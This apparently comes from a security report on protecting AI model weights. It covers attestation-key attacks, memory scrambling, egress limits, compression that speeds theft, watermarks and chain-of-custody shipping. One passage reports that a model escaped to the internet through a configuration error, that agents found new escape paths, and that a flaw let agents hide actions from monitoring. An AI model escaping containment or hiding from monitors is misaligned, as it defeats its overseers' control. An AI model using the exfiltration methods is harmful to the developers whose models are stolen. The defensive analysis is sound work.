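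The attacks exploit a trade-off in how server CPUs encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers avoided this weakness, but they supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, compared with 1 TB on servers. The older chips could hold only about 0.03 per cent of a 2 TB model in encrypted memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the existing chips with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

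For a model developer, the most serious result is the theft of attestation keys. An attacker with a stolen key can use an ordinary computer to send the developer's key service a forged attestation that the computer is a protected virtual machine running approved software. The signature would be valid, so the service would send the model's data key, and the attacker wouldn't need to collect 2 TB from a memory module. Chuang and colleagues took their Intel key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so checking for missed updates would not have helped.

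They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection, by presenting a report from an accelerator in a different computer. The systems they broke included dstack, a tool from Phala that Yin and Wang used in their speed tests. None of the three teams reported stealing a large model's weights. A thief would still need the encrypted file and a connection to the key service, though a rogue employee of the cloud provider might well have both.

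If the key service accepts any genuine Intel CPU, the attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to request the model without entering the data centre. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking where the hardware is, or accepting only specific CPUs known to be in secure places. Intel says platform owners can use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar check, in which an organisation vouches for the machine.

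Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against, and Intel repeated that position in its response to *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel also said it did not plan to list the two DDR4 attacks in the public register of security flaws, but noted that an optional integrity feature on newer chips adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

Intel has a reasonable case, since it published this limit in 2021 and customers could have read it. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machine. When NVIDIA announced a cloud service with Blackwell accelerators in 2026, it said the service kept out unauthorised parties, "including the infrastructure operators". A buyer could easily take that to cover an operator who opens the server.

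Some attacks don't require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Guards and locked doors would not stop this attack, so a developer should also remove a processor model from its approved list when researchers break that model's security.

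### CloakLM: scattering the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for an attacker who can capture raw data from the PCIe link or the accelerator's memory but doesn't control the server's software. The attacker might use a neighbouring machine, another customer's accelerator or a device attached to the hardware. Standard software makes such captures easy to interpret because it stores each table of weights in one continuous block and keeps the layers in order.

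CloakLM disrupts that order by loading the layers in a random sequence, scattering their contents across memory in 2 MB pages, and filling the PCIe link with meaningless traffic. The model still runs normally because the accelerator keeps a map of where each page is. In an 8-billion-parameter model, CloakLM cut the share of the weights' address ranges stored in continuous stretches from 91 to 2 per cent.

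The researchers then tried to rebuild models from memory copied with the TunnelS method. They recovered up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not recover even 64 MB in the same time with it. A 64 MB piece fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. In a simulation of Hermes, the accuracy of a small stolen classifier fell from about 90 to 50 per cent, no better than guessing between its two answers. The extra PCIe traffic also lengthened the theft of 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

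Once the model was running, CloakLM caused no measured slowdown in normal operation, provided that it reshuffled the pages no more than about once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. The extra traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of an 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to that of a 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load.

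These tests don't show how well CloakLM would protect a frontier model. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, and the attacker in the memory test only tried different orders of the pages. Every weight is still present in plaintext, so a more skilled attacker might find patterns that show which pages belong together. They could also work on the stolen copy for months. Jain and colleagues want reconstruction to cost more than training an equivalent model, which for a frontier model could mean tens of millions of dollars. An eight-hour test is very weak evidence that reconstruction would be that expensive.

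CloakLM also gives no protection against an attacker who controls the operating system or hypervisor, because that attacker can read the page map. It therefore cannot defend against many cloud administrators. Confidential computing is designed to stop them, so the two methods could complement each other, with CloakLM making a raw copy of the accelerator's memory harder to use.

### Renting machines in someone else's building

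For a developer that rents servers, the main benefit of confidential computing is that far fewer people can read the weights. On an ordinary rented server, an administrator or a hacker who broke into the provider's management software could copy the weights from memory remotely. With confidential computing, either of them would need a flaw in the hardware or the approved software, or help from someone who can open the server. The improvement in security is large and the machine runs only a few per cent slower, so a developer that has to rent should insist on it.

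People who can open the server are still a threat, and the 2025 attacks showed that the equipment they need can cost less than a laptop. A good cloud provider can watch its technicians and record every visit. This protection is much weaker when the customer owns the building. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models in customers' own data centres, on Blackwell servers with confidential computing. A dishonest customer could spend as much time alone with those servers as it liked.

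A developer should therefore place its most valuable models only in buildings whose guards and maintenance staff it has good reason to trust. It should require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server, and its key service should accept only the CPUs installed in those buildings. If a server leaves for repair, the developer should remove its CPUs from the approved list and inspect the machine before adding them back.

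## Copying weights out over the network, and limits on outgoing data

An intruder who can log in to a server with permission to read the model can copy it without physically opening the machine. Disk and line encryption don't prevent this, because the system decrypts the file for any authorised account.

A thief still has to move the file out of the developer's network, and the size of the weights helps protect them by making this slow. A list of a million passwords takes up about 32 MB and passes through a 10 Mbit/s connection in 26 seconds, while a 2 TB model takes 18.5 days. A developer can use this difference by setting an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a network in a given time.

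### An employee who copied files for almost a year

An employee with valid access can keep copying files for months, as the case of Linwei Ding at Google shows, although the reported thefts involved trade secrets other than weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on technology for its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, Ding downloaded the material to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit cites a 2025 indictment that alleged more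 than 1,000.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison for stealing the trade secrets. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

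If Ding took 1,000 files of 1 MB each, he moved about 1 GB in 346 days, too little to trigger any limit designed to catch a model. Copying 2 TB over the same period would mean moving about 5.8 GB a day. That might pass for an engineer's ordinary uploads unless somebody adds up the total over several months.

Ding used his employer's cloud service, so a filter that checked only which company's servers received the data might have let the uploads through. A developer also needs to know which account is receiving the data.

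### Where an egress limit sits and what it counts

The limit on outgoing data belongs at the edge of the secure network that holds the weights, on equipment that the model servers can't reconfigure. An intruder who controls a server could switch off a limit that runs on it. The limit covers only network traffic, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

The simplest system counts the bytes each machine sends and slows or blocks anything over a set cap. A per-machine cap isn't enough if the intruder controls many machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. With a 2 TB model, each server would send only 200 MB, which takes 160 seconds at 10 Mbit/s. A developer also needs a cap on the total data leaving the site.

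An alarm should go off well before traffic reaches the cap. Suppose a research network normally sends out 20 GB of results and logs a day, and the alarm goes off at 30 GB. A thief who adds 9 GB a day never triggers it and has all 2 TB of the weights after 222 days. A running total for each account would reveal the theft much sooner, since after 90 days it would include 810 GB of unexplained traffic.

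Lower thresholds for outgoing data catch more thieves but also interrupt more legitimate work, and staff who receive false alarms every day soon ignore them. The developer can reduce this problem by sending approved copies of the model over a separate route, so that legitimate work never requires sending terabytes over the ordinary connection.

Rinberg and colleagues sort leaks by speed. A very fast leak ends before anyone can react. One that takes days or weeks gives staff time to step in, and if it takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth stealing. A limit on outgoing data can slow a leak enough for the other defences to work, though it can't make theft impossible.

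### Services that have to send data out

A developer can set a very low limit on outgoing data from a training network, because little has to leave it. The servers that handle customer requests are harder to restrict. Rinberg and colleagues note that a provider often has to let hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of its data centres.

The amount of outgoing data a customer needs depends mainly on the kind of output. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that ten pages of text a day is only 30 kilobytes. Adding one image raises the total to about 1.5 MB, adding half an hour of speech raises it to 30 MB, and adding half an hour of video raises it to more than 1.1 GB. Text alone for 100 million customers adds up to 3 TB a day, which is more than the whole 2 TB model, so a service of that size can't set its total cap low enough to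 prevent the model from being copied out.

A provider can keep each server's limit close to what its customers need and compress answers before sending them. Brown and colleagues also suggest physically separating the language model from the systems that generate images and speech. The servers holding the language model's weights would then send out only that model's output, and the high-volume image and speech traffic would come from machines without those weights.

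Unusual traffic is easier to spot on a server that only answers requests, because the server does the same job all day. But customer demand rises and falls sharply, which makes theft somewhat harder to detect. A thief could also hide weights inside the answers, so researchers are developing ways to check whether the model would have produced a given answer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

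Anthropic announced its egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and includes them among more than 100 new security controls. The report doesn't state the cap, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before being detected, even after breaking into Anthropic's other systems. It added that it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

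To set the limits, Anthropic's staff had to find out how data was leaving its systems. The company says this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

Anthropic uses two-party control for access to the weights. An employee who wants access signs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker therefore can't reach the weights with just one stolen account, but an employee whose request is approved could still misuse the access.

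Anthropic excluded that risk from its May 2025 protections. They cover "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process weights, but not anyone who can request temporary access. They therefore exclude an employee whose access to weights is like Ding's access to the files he took. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop disgruntled employees. Anthropic said it was working on protections against more sophisticated insiders.

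OpenAI also lists egress controls among its defences, along with access controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarises OpenAI's earlier account of time-limited access for researchers and special controls on unreleased weights.

In October 2026 OpenAI isolated its training systems more tightly. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. OpenAI did this to contain the models, one of which had used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. A network with no route to the internet also removes a thief's simplest way to send weights out.

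OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of AI agents try to break through them, and the agents found new paths to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A human intruder might use the same gaps to steal weights, and an egress limit works only on routes the developer knows about. The intruder could also be an AI agent, which is another reason to keep research models in isolated environments, a practice that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes.

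Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the added security would justify the burden on a company that did this alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek article on OpenAI's change, reports his view and adds that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier. Adler's objection is strong for daily research, which involves thousands of people and many outside tools, but much weaker for stored copies of a finished model, which few people need to access.

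### How small a thief can make the model

Limits on outgoing data are much less effective if a thief can shrink the model file first. A thief can compress the file further than a developer who needs the model to run quickly and well, because the thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training on other machines. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this makes the file, using two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

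The repaired models were tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The original models use 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
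| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points, while a leading method designed for everyday use reduced the model's accuracy to chance at the same size. The repair took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.014 per cent of the 7 trillion used to train the original. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

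The exam score probably understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the same repaired copy assigned the correct next token about a third less probability, on geometric average, than the original did. This loss is noticeable, but many thieves would accept it.

The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, one-twentieth as much as the smaller model, so a thief who trained it for longer might recover more of its ability.

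The evidence for compression of 100 times or more is much weaker. It is based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on how well the model works afterward. By that measure, larger models were generally easier to compress, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stayed close to the original at 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold compression. Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations on the Llama models, so their study does not show whether such a copy would be useful. A cautious developer should still plan for the possibility that it would be, since frontier models are larger than any model tested.

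The effect on a 10 Mbit/s cap is large. The last column below assumes that the developer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day.

| Compression | Data to send | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Chance of catching the thief in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 86 per cent |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 28 hours | 11 per cent |
| 100 times | 20 GB | 4.4 hours | 2 per cent |

To make the theft take 18.5 days again, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 0.6 Mbit/s if the weights are compressed 16-fold, or 0.1 Mbit/s if they are compressed 100-fold. A research network that sends out only text and small logs could work within 0.1 Mbit/s, or about 1 GB a day, but a busy public service could not.

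Brown and colleagues made their own estimate for a public service running a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. They assumed that the provider sends out only the data customers need and checks its format, so the thief can use only a small part of the ordinary traffic. With 32-fold compression and the assumptions most favourable to the thief, their formula gives the following times.

| What customers receive | Full weights | Compressed weights |
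|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, images and speech | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, speech and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For a service that handles text and images, compressing the weights cuts the time needed to steal them from months to days. For a text-only service, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent, assuming the provider has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. Brown and colleagues call that detection rate highly situational, and a provider that watches its servers closely should have a higher one.

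Other assumptions also favour the thief. Compressing the weights by a factor of 32 leaves half a bit per weight, less than in any Qwen2 version tested. The estimate doesn't account for heavier traffic attracting more attention, or for the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which staff might notice. The times are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast, but the difference between text and video is so large that it would remain even if these assumptions changed considerably. A developer should reconsider a service's egress limits before adding video to it.

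### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways to protect a model by changing its weights. One was to train the model so that its weights are harder to compress. After 100 million tokens of this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Even a 10 per cent larger file would only lengthen a 28-hour theft to about 31 hours.

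Another defence is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. If a model used two weights only by multiplying them together, it could store them as 4 and 6 today and as 3 and 8 tomorrow, since both pairs multiply to 24. Real models allow similar changes to whole tables of weights. A thief who needs several days to copy the model would then have parts of different versions that don't work together.

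The researchers got around this defence by using the product, which stays the same, as a common reference for the pieces. In their test, one layer of the model worked again after tens of training steps. Restoring all the layers together was much harder, so the defence may still add to a thief's work, but they concluded it isn't sufficient alone.

They considered forensic watermarks the most promising of the three. A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that identifies the model, or the particular copy, after a leak. Brown and colleagues made small changes to selected weights in one layer to store a 128-bit message, which can record when and where the copy was made. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one NVIDIA A100 accelerator. After they trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the mark's bits were wrong, and an error-correcting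 code recovered the whole message.

If a leaked copy of the weights turns up, the developer can use a watermark to identify which server it came from and when. This helps staff fix the weakness and gives lawyers evidence, but the watermark does not prevent the leak. The developer also needs the leaked weights to read the mark, so it does not help against a thief who keeps the file private and sells only the model's answers.

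The test was also easier on the watermark than the theft the same researchers describe. Their thief compresses the weights severely and then repairs the model by training it on 50 million to 1 billion tokens, at least 40 times as many as the test used. They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Developers should still mark every copy they make, since marking takes so little effort, but there is no good evidence yet that the mark would survive what a careful thief might do to the weights.

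## Sending model files by post, courier and hand

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of OpenAI's o3 model in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The weights were to be installed on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Joshua Keating, who toured the laboratory in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirm that OpenAI's models run on Venado, but neither mentions how the files got there, so Keating's report is the only evidence for the briefcases and guards. He doesn't say whether the drives were encrypted, which matters more to the safety of the weights than whether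 the briefcases were locked.

### Why developers still ship drives

According to Keating, the laboratory's computers form a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so somebody had to carry the files in. The air gap alone didn't require a guarded journey, because OpenAI could have sent an encrypted copy to an ordinary computer near the laboratory, where staff could have put it on a drive and walked it through the gate. Carrying the drive the whole way avoids leaving a copy on that computer. But each new version of the model needs another delivery, because a closed network can't download an update.

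Shipping a drive can also be faster than sending the files over a network. If delivery takes *T* seconds and the line carries *r* bits per second, the drive arrives first when the files exceed *rT / 8* bytes. For a two-day courier, that is about 2.2 TB on a 100 Mbit/s line and 216 TB on a 10 Gbit/s line. A single 2 TB model is therefore rarely worth shipping for speed alone. Fifty full training checkpoints of 12 TB each would take 5.6 days to send at 10 Gbit/s, so the courier could be faster if the copying at each end is quick.

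The Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a Chinese AI developer that moved data by hand to save time. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 TB of training data, which the developer's engineers had decided could take months to send over the internet. At 100 Mbit/s it would have taken 74 days. Carrying the drives there in one day is equivalent to sending the data at about 7.4 Gbit/s. The engineers loaded the data onto some 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including model parameters.

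Speed explains the return journey less well. Sending 500 GB at 100 Mbit/s takes about 11 hours, so the company could have sent the results home overnight. Huang and Lin don't say why it carried them instead, though they describe a company trying to avoid attention. They rely partly on people involved in the planning and don't name the company or the data centre. Malaysia said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

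Shipping is also inflexible. Before the trip, the company spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because major changes would be hard once the drives had left China. A developer that delivers a model to a closed network has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a single damaged file can require another journey.

Distrust of the network carrier is a weaker reason to ship model files on a drive, because encryption already hides the contents of a transfer. Export rules can apply to a drive that someone carries across a border as well as to a download, and customs officers can stop the person carrying it.

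### What can happen on the way

On 18 October 2007 an employee of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, posted two discs to the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments. The discs held details of 25 million child benefit recipients, including millions of bank accounts. According to Taxation (2008), the sender put them in a padded bag and used HMRC's internal post, which the delivery company TNT ran without tracking. Nobody ever found them at the NAO. The internal post didn't normally serve the address, although TNT said it had the address on record. With no tracking or signatures along the route, HMRC had no record of where the discs disappeared.

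ITPro's *Email trail of missing HMRC discs* describes emails in which the NAO asked for delivery "as safely as possible". The NAO's lead auditor phoned HMRC on 23 October to ask where the discs were. People at both organisations were mainly worried about finishing the audit, and HMRC sent a duplicate set by courier two days later. The government told Parliament about the loss on 20 November, 33 days after the discs were posted. Out-Law's *HMRC loses records on 25 million people in the post* (2007) reports that HMRC's chairman resigned.

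Out-Law describes the discs as password-protected, which could mean two things. Software may use the password to derive an encryption key, in which case the protection is as good as the password. Or one program may require the password to open a file that other programs can read without it. If HMRC had encrypted the discs well and kept the key in the office, posting a second set and carrying on with the audit would have been close to the right response.

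Poynter (2008) examined the child benefit data loss for the government in *Review of information security at HM Revenue and Customs*. ITPro's *Two reports slam HMRC for data breach* quotes him calling the loss "entirely avoidable", and Accountancy Age's *Child benefit data loss a communication muddle, claims Poynter* reports his finding that hand delivery could have prevented it. Poynter also criticised the decision to give the NAO the full data. Emails show that concerns about cost had limited HMRC's ability to remove personal details first.

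A model developer could easily make the same mistake. A customer who only wants to run the trillion-parameter model needs 2 TB of weights, but an engineer in a hurry might pack the full 12 TB training checkpoint. The extra data would make it easier for the customer, or a thief, to resume training.

HMRC later restricted who could write data to removable drives and introduced new controls on bulk transfers. iTnews' *Poynter review* adds that HMRC was developing a secure way to send data to outside partners electronically. Secure electronic transfer is usually better than improving postal procedures when a recipient needs regular deliveries and has a network connection.

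A developer will notice if a parcel goes missing, but may not notice if somebody copies the drive and sends it on, because the parcel may still arrive on time and look untouched. Reading 2 TB at 500 MB per second, an ordinary speed for a solid-state drive, takes 67 minutes, a delay that a driver could explain as a lunch break.

Many drives count how often they have been powered up, and some also count how much data has been read from them. The sender can record these numbers before packing the drive, and the recipient can check them on arrival. An unexplained 2 TB increase in the amount of data read would be strong evidence of copying. Unchanged counts are weaker evidence that nobody copied the drive, because a well-equipped attacker may be able to reset the counters or read the memory chips directly.

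Someone with access to the parcel could also alter the drive. If the attacker changes the weights, for instance so that the model gives bad advice on certain subjects, a signed hash will reveal the change. Altered firmware, the software that runs the drive, is harder to detect. The drive could return every model file correctly, so that all the hashes match, and still attack the computer it is connected to.

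### A custody procedure, from encryption to erasure

A chain of custody is a record of who held an item, when, and in what condition they passed it on. For a model on a drive, the full procedure has ten steps.

1. The developer encrypts the files with a new key, used only for this shipment. Anyone who steals or copies the drive then gets only ciphertext.
2. The developer hashes each encrypted file and signs a list of the hashes, together with the model version, the shipment number and the drive's serial number. The recipient can use the list to detect damaged, altered or substituted files.
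3. Staff read the files back to catch a faulty copy, then pack the drive in two layers with numbered seals. They send photographs of the seals separately, so that an attacker can't open the parcel and simply apply new ones.
4. The developer sends the key by another route, such as a different courier or an encrypted connection. A thief now has to succeed twice.
5. Everyone who takes the parcel signs for it, writes down the time and checks the seals. If it disappears or someone opens it, the log narrows down where.
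6. The recipient inspects the package and compares the seals and serial number with the developer's records before connecting the drive to anything. This can reveal an opened parcel or a swapped drive.
7. The recipient connects the drive to an isolated computer and checks the signature and hashes. This catches any change to the files that left no mark on the packaging.
8. Staff copy the verified files to clean storage, connect that storage to the closed network and decrypt the files there. The network never comes into direct contact with the shipped drive, so altered firmware has less chance of reaching it.
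9. The recipient sends back a signed receipt. If it doesn't arrive by an agreed deadline, the developer starts searching that day.
10. Once the recipient has encrypted its copy under its own key, both sides erase the shipping copies and destroy the shipping key. Nobody can then use a leaked shipping key to decrypt a forgotten drive, unless someone took a copy of the key earlier.

Step 4 gives more protection if the developer releases the key only after the recipient has finished step 7. The recipient can do those checks without the key because the hashes are of the encrypted files. If the parcel never arrives, or arrives with a broken seal, the developer can keep the key and start again.

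If the customer's systems are air-gapped, holding back the key may mean paying for a second courier trip. The developer can avoid this by giving the customer a hardware security module beforehand and encrypting the shipping key so that only that module can decrypt it. The encrypted key can then travel on the same drive as the model. However, the developer can no longer withhold the key if the inspection finds a problem, and an intruder who gains control of the module could use it to decrypt a stolen drive.

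Step 2 includes the model version and shipment number because a valid signature only proves that the developer once signed the list. Without these details, an attacker could put a drive from last year's delivery in this year's parcel, and its signature would still be valid. The recipient would then install an old model, perhaps one with a known weakness. The recipient also needs the developer's public key before the drive arrives. If the key came on the drive, someone who replaced the files could replace the key too.

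US rules for classified information contain many of the same precautions. *§ 2001.46 Transmission*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires two layers of packaging that hide the contents and show signs of tampering. The inner layer states the classification, but nothing on the outer one may reveal that the contents are classified. A developer should likewise keep the words "model weights" off the outer label. The recipient must inspect the package for tampering, confirm its contents and promptly acknowledge receipt of any Secret or Top Secret material.

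The regulation also lets an agency use a special container instead of a courier on direct flights. The container must show evidence of forced entry and have an electronic seal that would reveal covert entry. An ordinary tamper-evident bag may show a hurried opening but not a skilled one, so a developer shouldn't treat an intact bag as proof that nobody has read the drive.

For step 5, a US Department of Energy rule, reproduced by FindLaw, covers receipts for secret nuclear information. The receipt identifies the material, the date of shipment, the sender and the recipient, and the recipient signs it whenever custody changes. Receipts like these would have given HMRC almost everything it needed to find out who last had its discs.

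### Post, courier, transfer appliance or escort

NIST's general security control for moving storage media, MP-5, lets the organisation choose the carrier. FedRAMP's *Media Protection*, part of a US government programme for approving cloud services, reproduces its requirements. The organisation must protect media outside controlled areas, account for them, document their transport and limit transport work to authorised people. An optional addition calls for an identified custodian. NIST's commentary, quoted on myctrl.tools, mentions encryption and locked containers as possible protections and allows outside couriers.

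MP-5 lets each organisation choose its own protections, so one developer could comply by using an encrypted drive and another by relying on a locked box. A customer should ask which protections a developer has chosen rather than whether it complies.

The US government's rules for classified information are more specific about carriers. Most developers don't have to follow these rules, because a commercial model's weights are not normally classified, but the rules show how much protection the government expects from each kind of carrier.

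| Method | Record of custody | Highest US classification allowed | Main weakness for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first-class post | Little or none | Confidential, and only to a US government facility | Nobody can say where a loss happened |
| Registered post | Signed delivery | Secret | Many strangers handle the parcel |
| Approved overnight courier | Tracking and a signature | Secret | Drivers may have no security clearance |
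| Cloud provider's transfer appliance | Depends on the carrier and the provider | No category of its own | The provider may control the key |
| Escorted carriage | Constant possession by a named person | Top Secret, if the escort has clearance | Expensive, and relies on the escort |

A service can be ruled out because it does not collect signatures. In August 2020 the US Postal Service was not collecting them for Express Mail, which the regulation otherwise allows for Secret material. The Information Security Oversight Office, ISOO (2020), therefore told agencies that registered post was the only postal method they could use for material classified Secret or lower. Senders using commercial couriers are not allowed to sign the release that lets a driver leave a parcel without a signature. The rules also ban street collection boxes and make the sender responsible for checking that an authorised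 person will be there to accept the delivery.

eCFR's *§ 117.15 Safeguarding classified information* covers government contractors, and it allows approved overnight companies to carry Secret parcels without being cleared for classified information. The government is relying on packaging, tracking and a short journey more than on the driver. Neither regulation lists encryption among the conditions for sending a parcel, perhaps because both cover paper as well as drives. A developer that copied the rules exactly could therefore send a readable model by overnight courier, which would be a serious mistake.

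A transfer appliance is a rugged storage unit that a cloud provider lends to customers such as model developers. The developer copies data onto it and sends it back, and the provider loads the data into its cloud. Appliances suit very large collections of checkpoints and typically encrypt what they store. They are less useful for delivering a model to an air-gapped site, because they normally go to the provider's data centre. The provider may manage the encryption key, so the developer should encrypt the model before copying it to the appliance.

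The regulations prohibit sending Top Secret material through the postal service or commercial carriers. They do allow approved electronic systems, so even material in this strictest category doesn't have to be physically carried if a secure enough connection exists. Someone carrying classified material by hand must keep it under constant protection and deliver it directly. A locked briefcase may serve as the outer packaging. This fits Keating's description of the Los Alamos delivery, though he doesn't say which rules OpenAI was following.

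Much of the contractor rule deals with ordinary ways a trip can go wrong. The employer makes an inventory before the courier leaves and another on return, and the courier carries a copy. If the trip will need overnight storage, the employer arranges a secure place in advance so the courier doesn't leave the material in a hotel safe. A shipment that needs escorts must have enough of them to watch it continuously. Their written instructions cover the route, each person's duties at stops and during loading, and alternative recipients if the first is unavailable.

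Under the contractor rule, airline security staff normally X-ray the courier's package. The courier must refuse if they ask to open it, but customs and other government officials can insist on opening it. On an international trip, the courier should therefore carry only encrypted files and have no way to obtain the key. A customs officer could then delay or confiscate the drive but couldn't read the model, even by pressuring the courier. The Chinese engineers in the Malaysia case divided their drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, but this wouldn't have helped if an officer had opened one and found readable data.

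### What a lost drive costs once it is encrypted

Suppose an encrypted drive disappears on Monday and the developer still has the only copy of the shipping key. Whoever has the drive can't read it. The developer encrypts the model again with a new key, sends a second drive and destroys the old key. The customer gets the model on Thursday instead of Tuesday, and the developer loses the price of a drive.

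If the first drive was readable, sending a second one solves only the customer's problem. The developer may never find out whether the first parcel fell behind a shelf in a sorting office or went to a rival, so it would have to act as though someone had the model.

The benefit depends on keeping the key and the drive apart. If unauthorized people obtain one drive in 100 and, independently, one key in 100, they obtain both in only one shipment in 10,000. But if both packages pass through the same depot, one dishonest employee could take both, and the risk of losing both could approach one in 100. A spy service would also deliberately try to get both. Using a second courier company helps against the dishonest employee but may do little against a government that can search both companies' parcels.

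If the developer sends the key over a network, someone who copied the drive could also record the transmission and later decrypt it with a quantum computer. Destroying the shipping key afterwards wouldn't prevent this, so the developer should use hybrid key exchange for this connection too, or have someone carry the key by hand.

Encryption makes armed guards harder to justify. Guards are good at preventing robbery, but a robber who takes an encrypted drive without its key hasn't obtained the model. An escort can still be worth paying for because constant supervision makes it harder to tamper with the drive and provides a second defence if somebody has made a mistake with the encryption, such as leaving the key in a text file beside the model. An escort is also worth more when a late delivery would be very costly.

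An encrypted drive sent by tracked courier seems sufficient for most commercial models, provided the sender withholds the key until the drive passes inspection. An escort makes more sense for a model that a capable state would go to great trouble to steal or sabotage. Guards without encryption would be a worse choice than encryption alone, since one corrupt escort could copy everything.

Even a well-run shipment reveals some information. The label shows the sender and recipient, and the drive's capacity puts an upper limit on the size of the model. The computer that prepares the drive handles the readable files, so an intruder on that computer could steal them without touching the parcel. Staff with access to both the drive and the key could copy the model before the seals go on, and every later check would still pass. The developer should make different people responsible for the drive and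 the key.

Once the customer decrypts the files, it has a complete model. At Los Alamos, the o3 weights run on a government computer inside a classified network, where OpenAI can't use its own network limits to stop someone from copying them. Before the drive leaves, the developer should therefore agree with the customer on who may copy the files, how the customer will store them and when it will erase them.

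## Files sent to the wrong recipient or shared too widely

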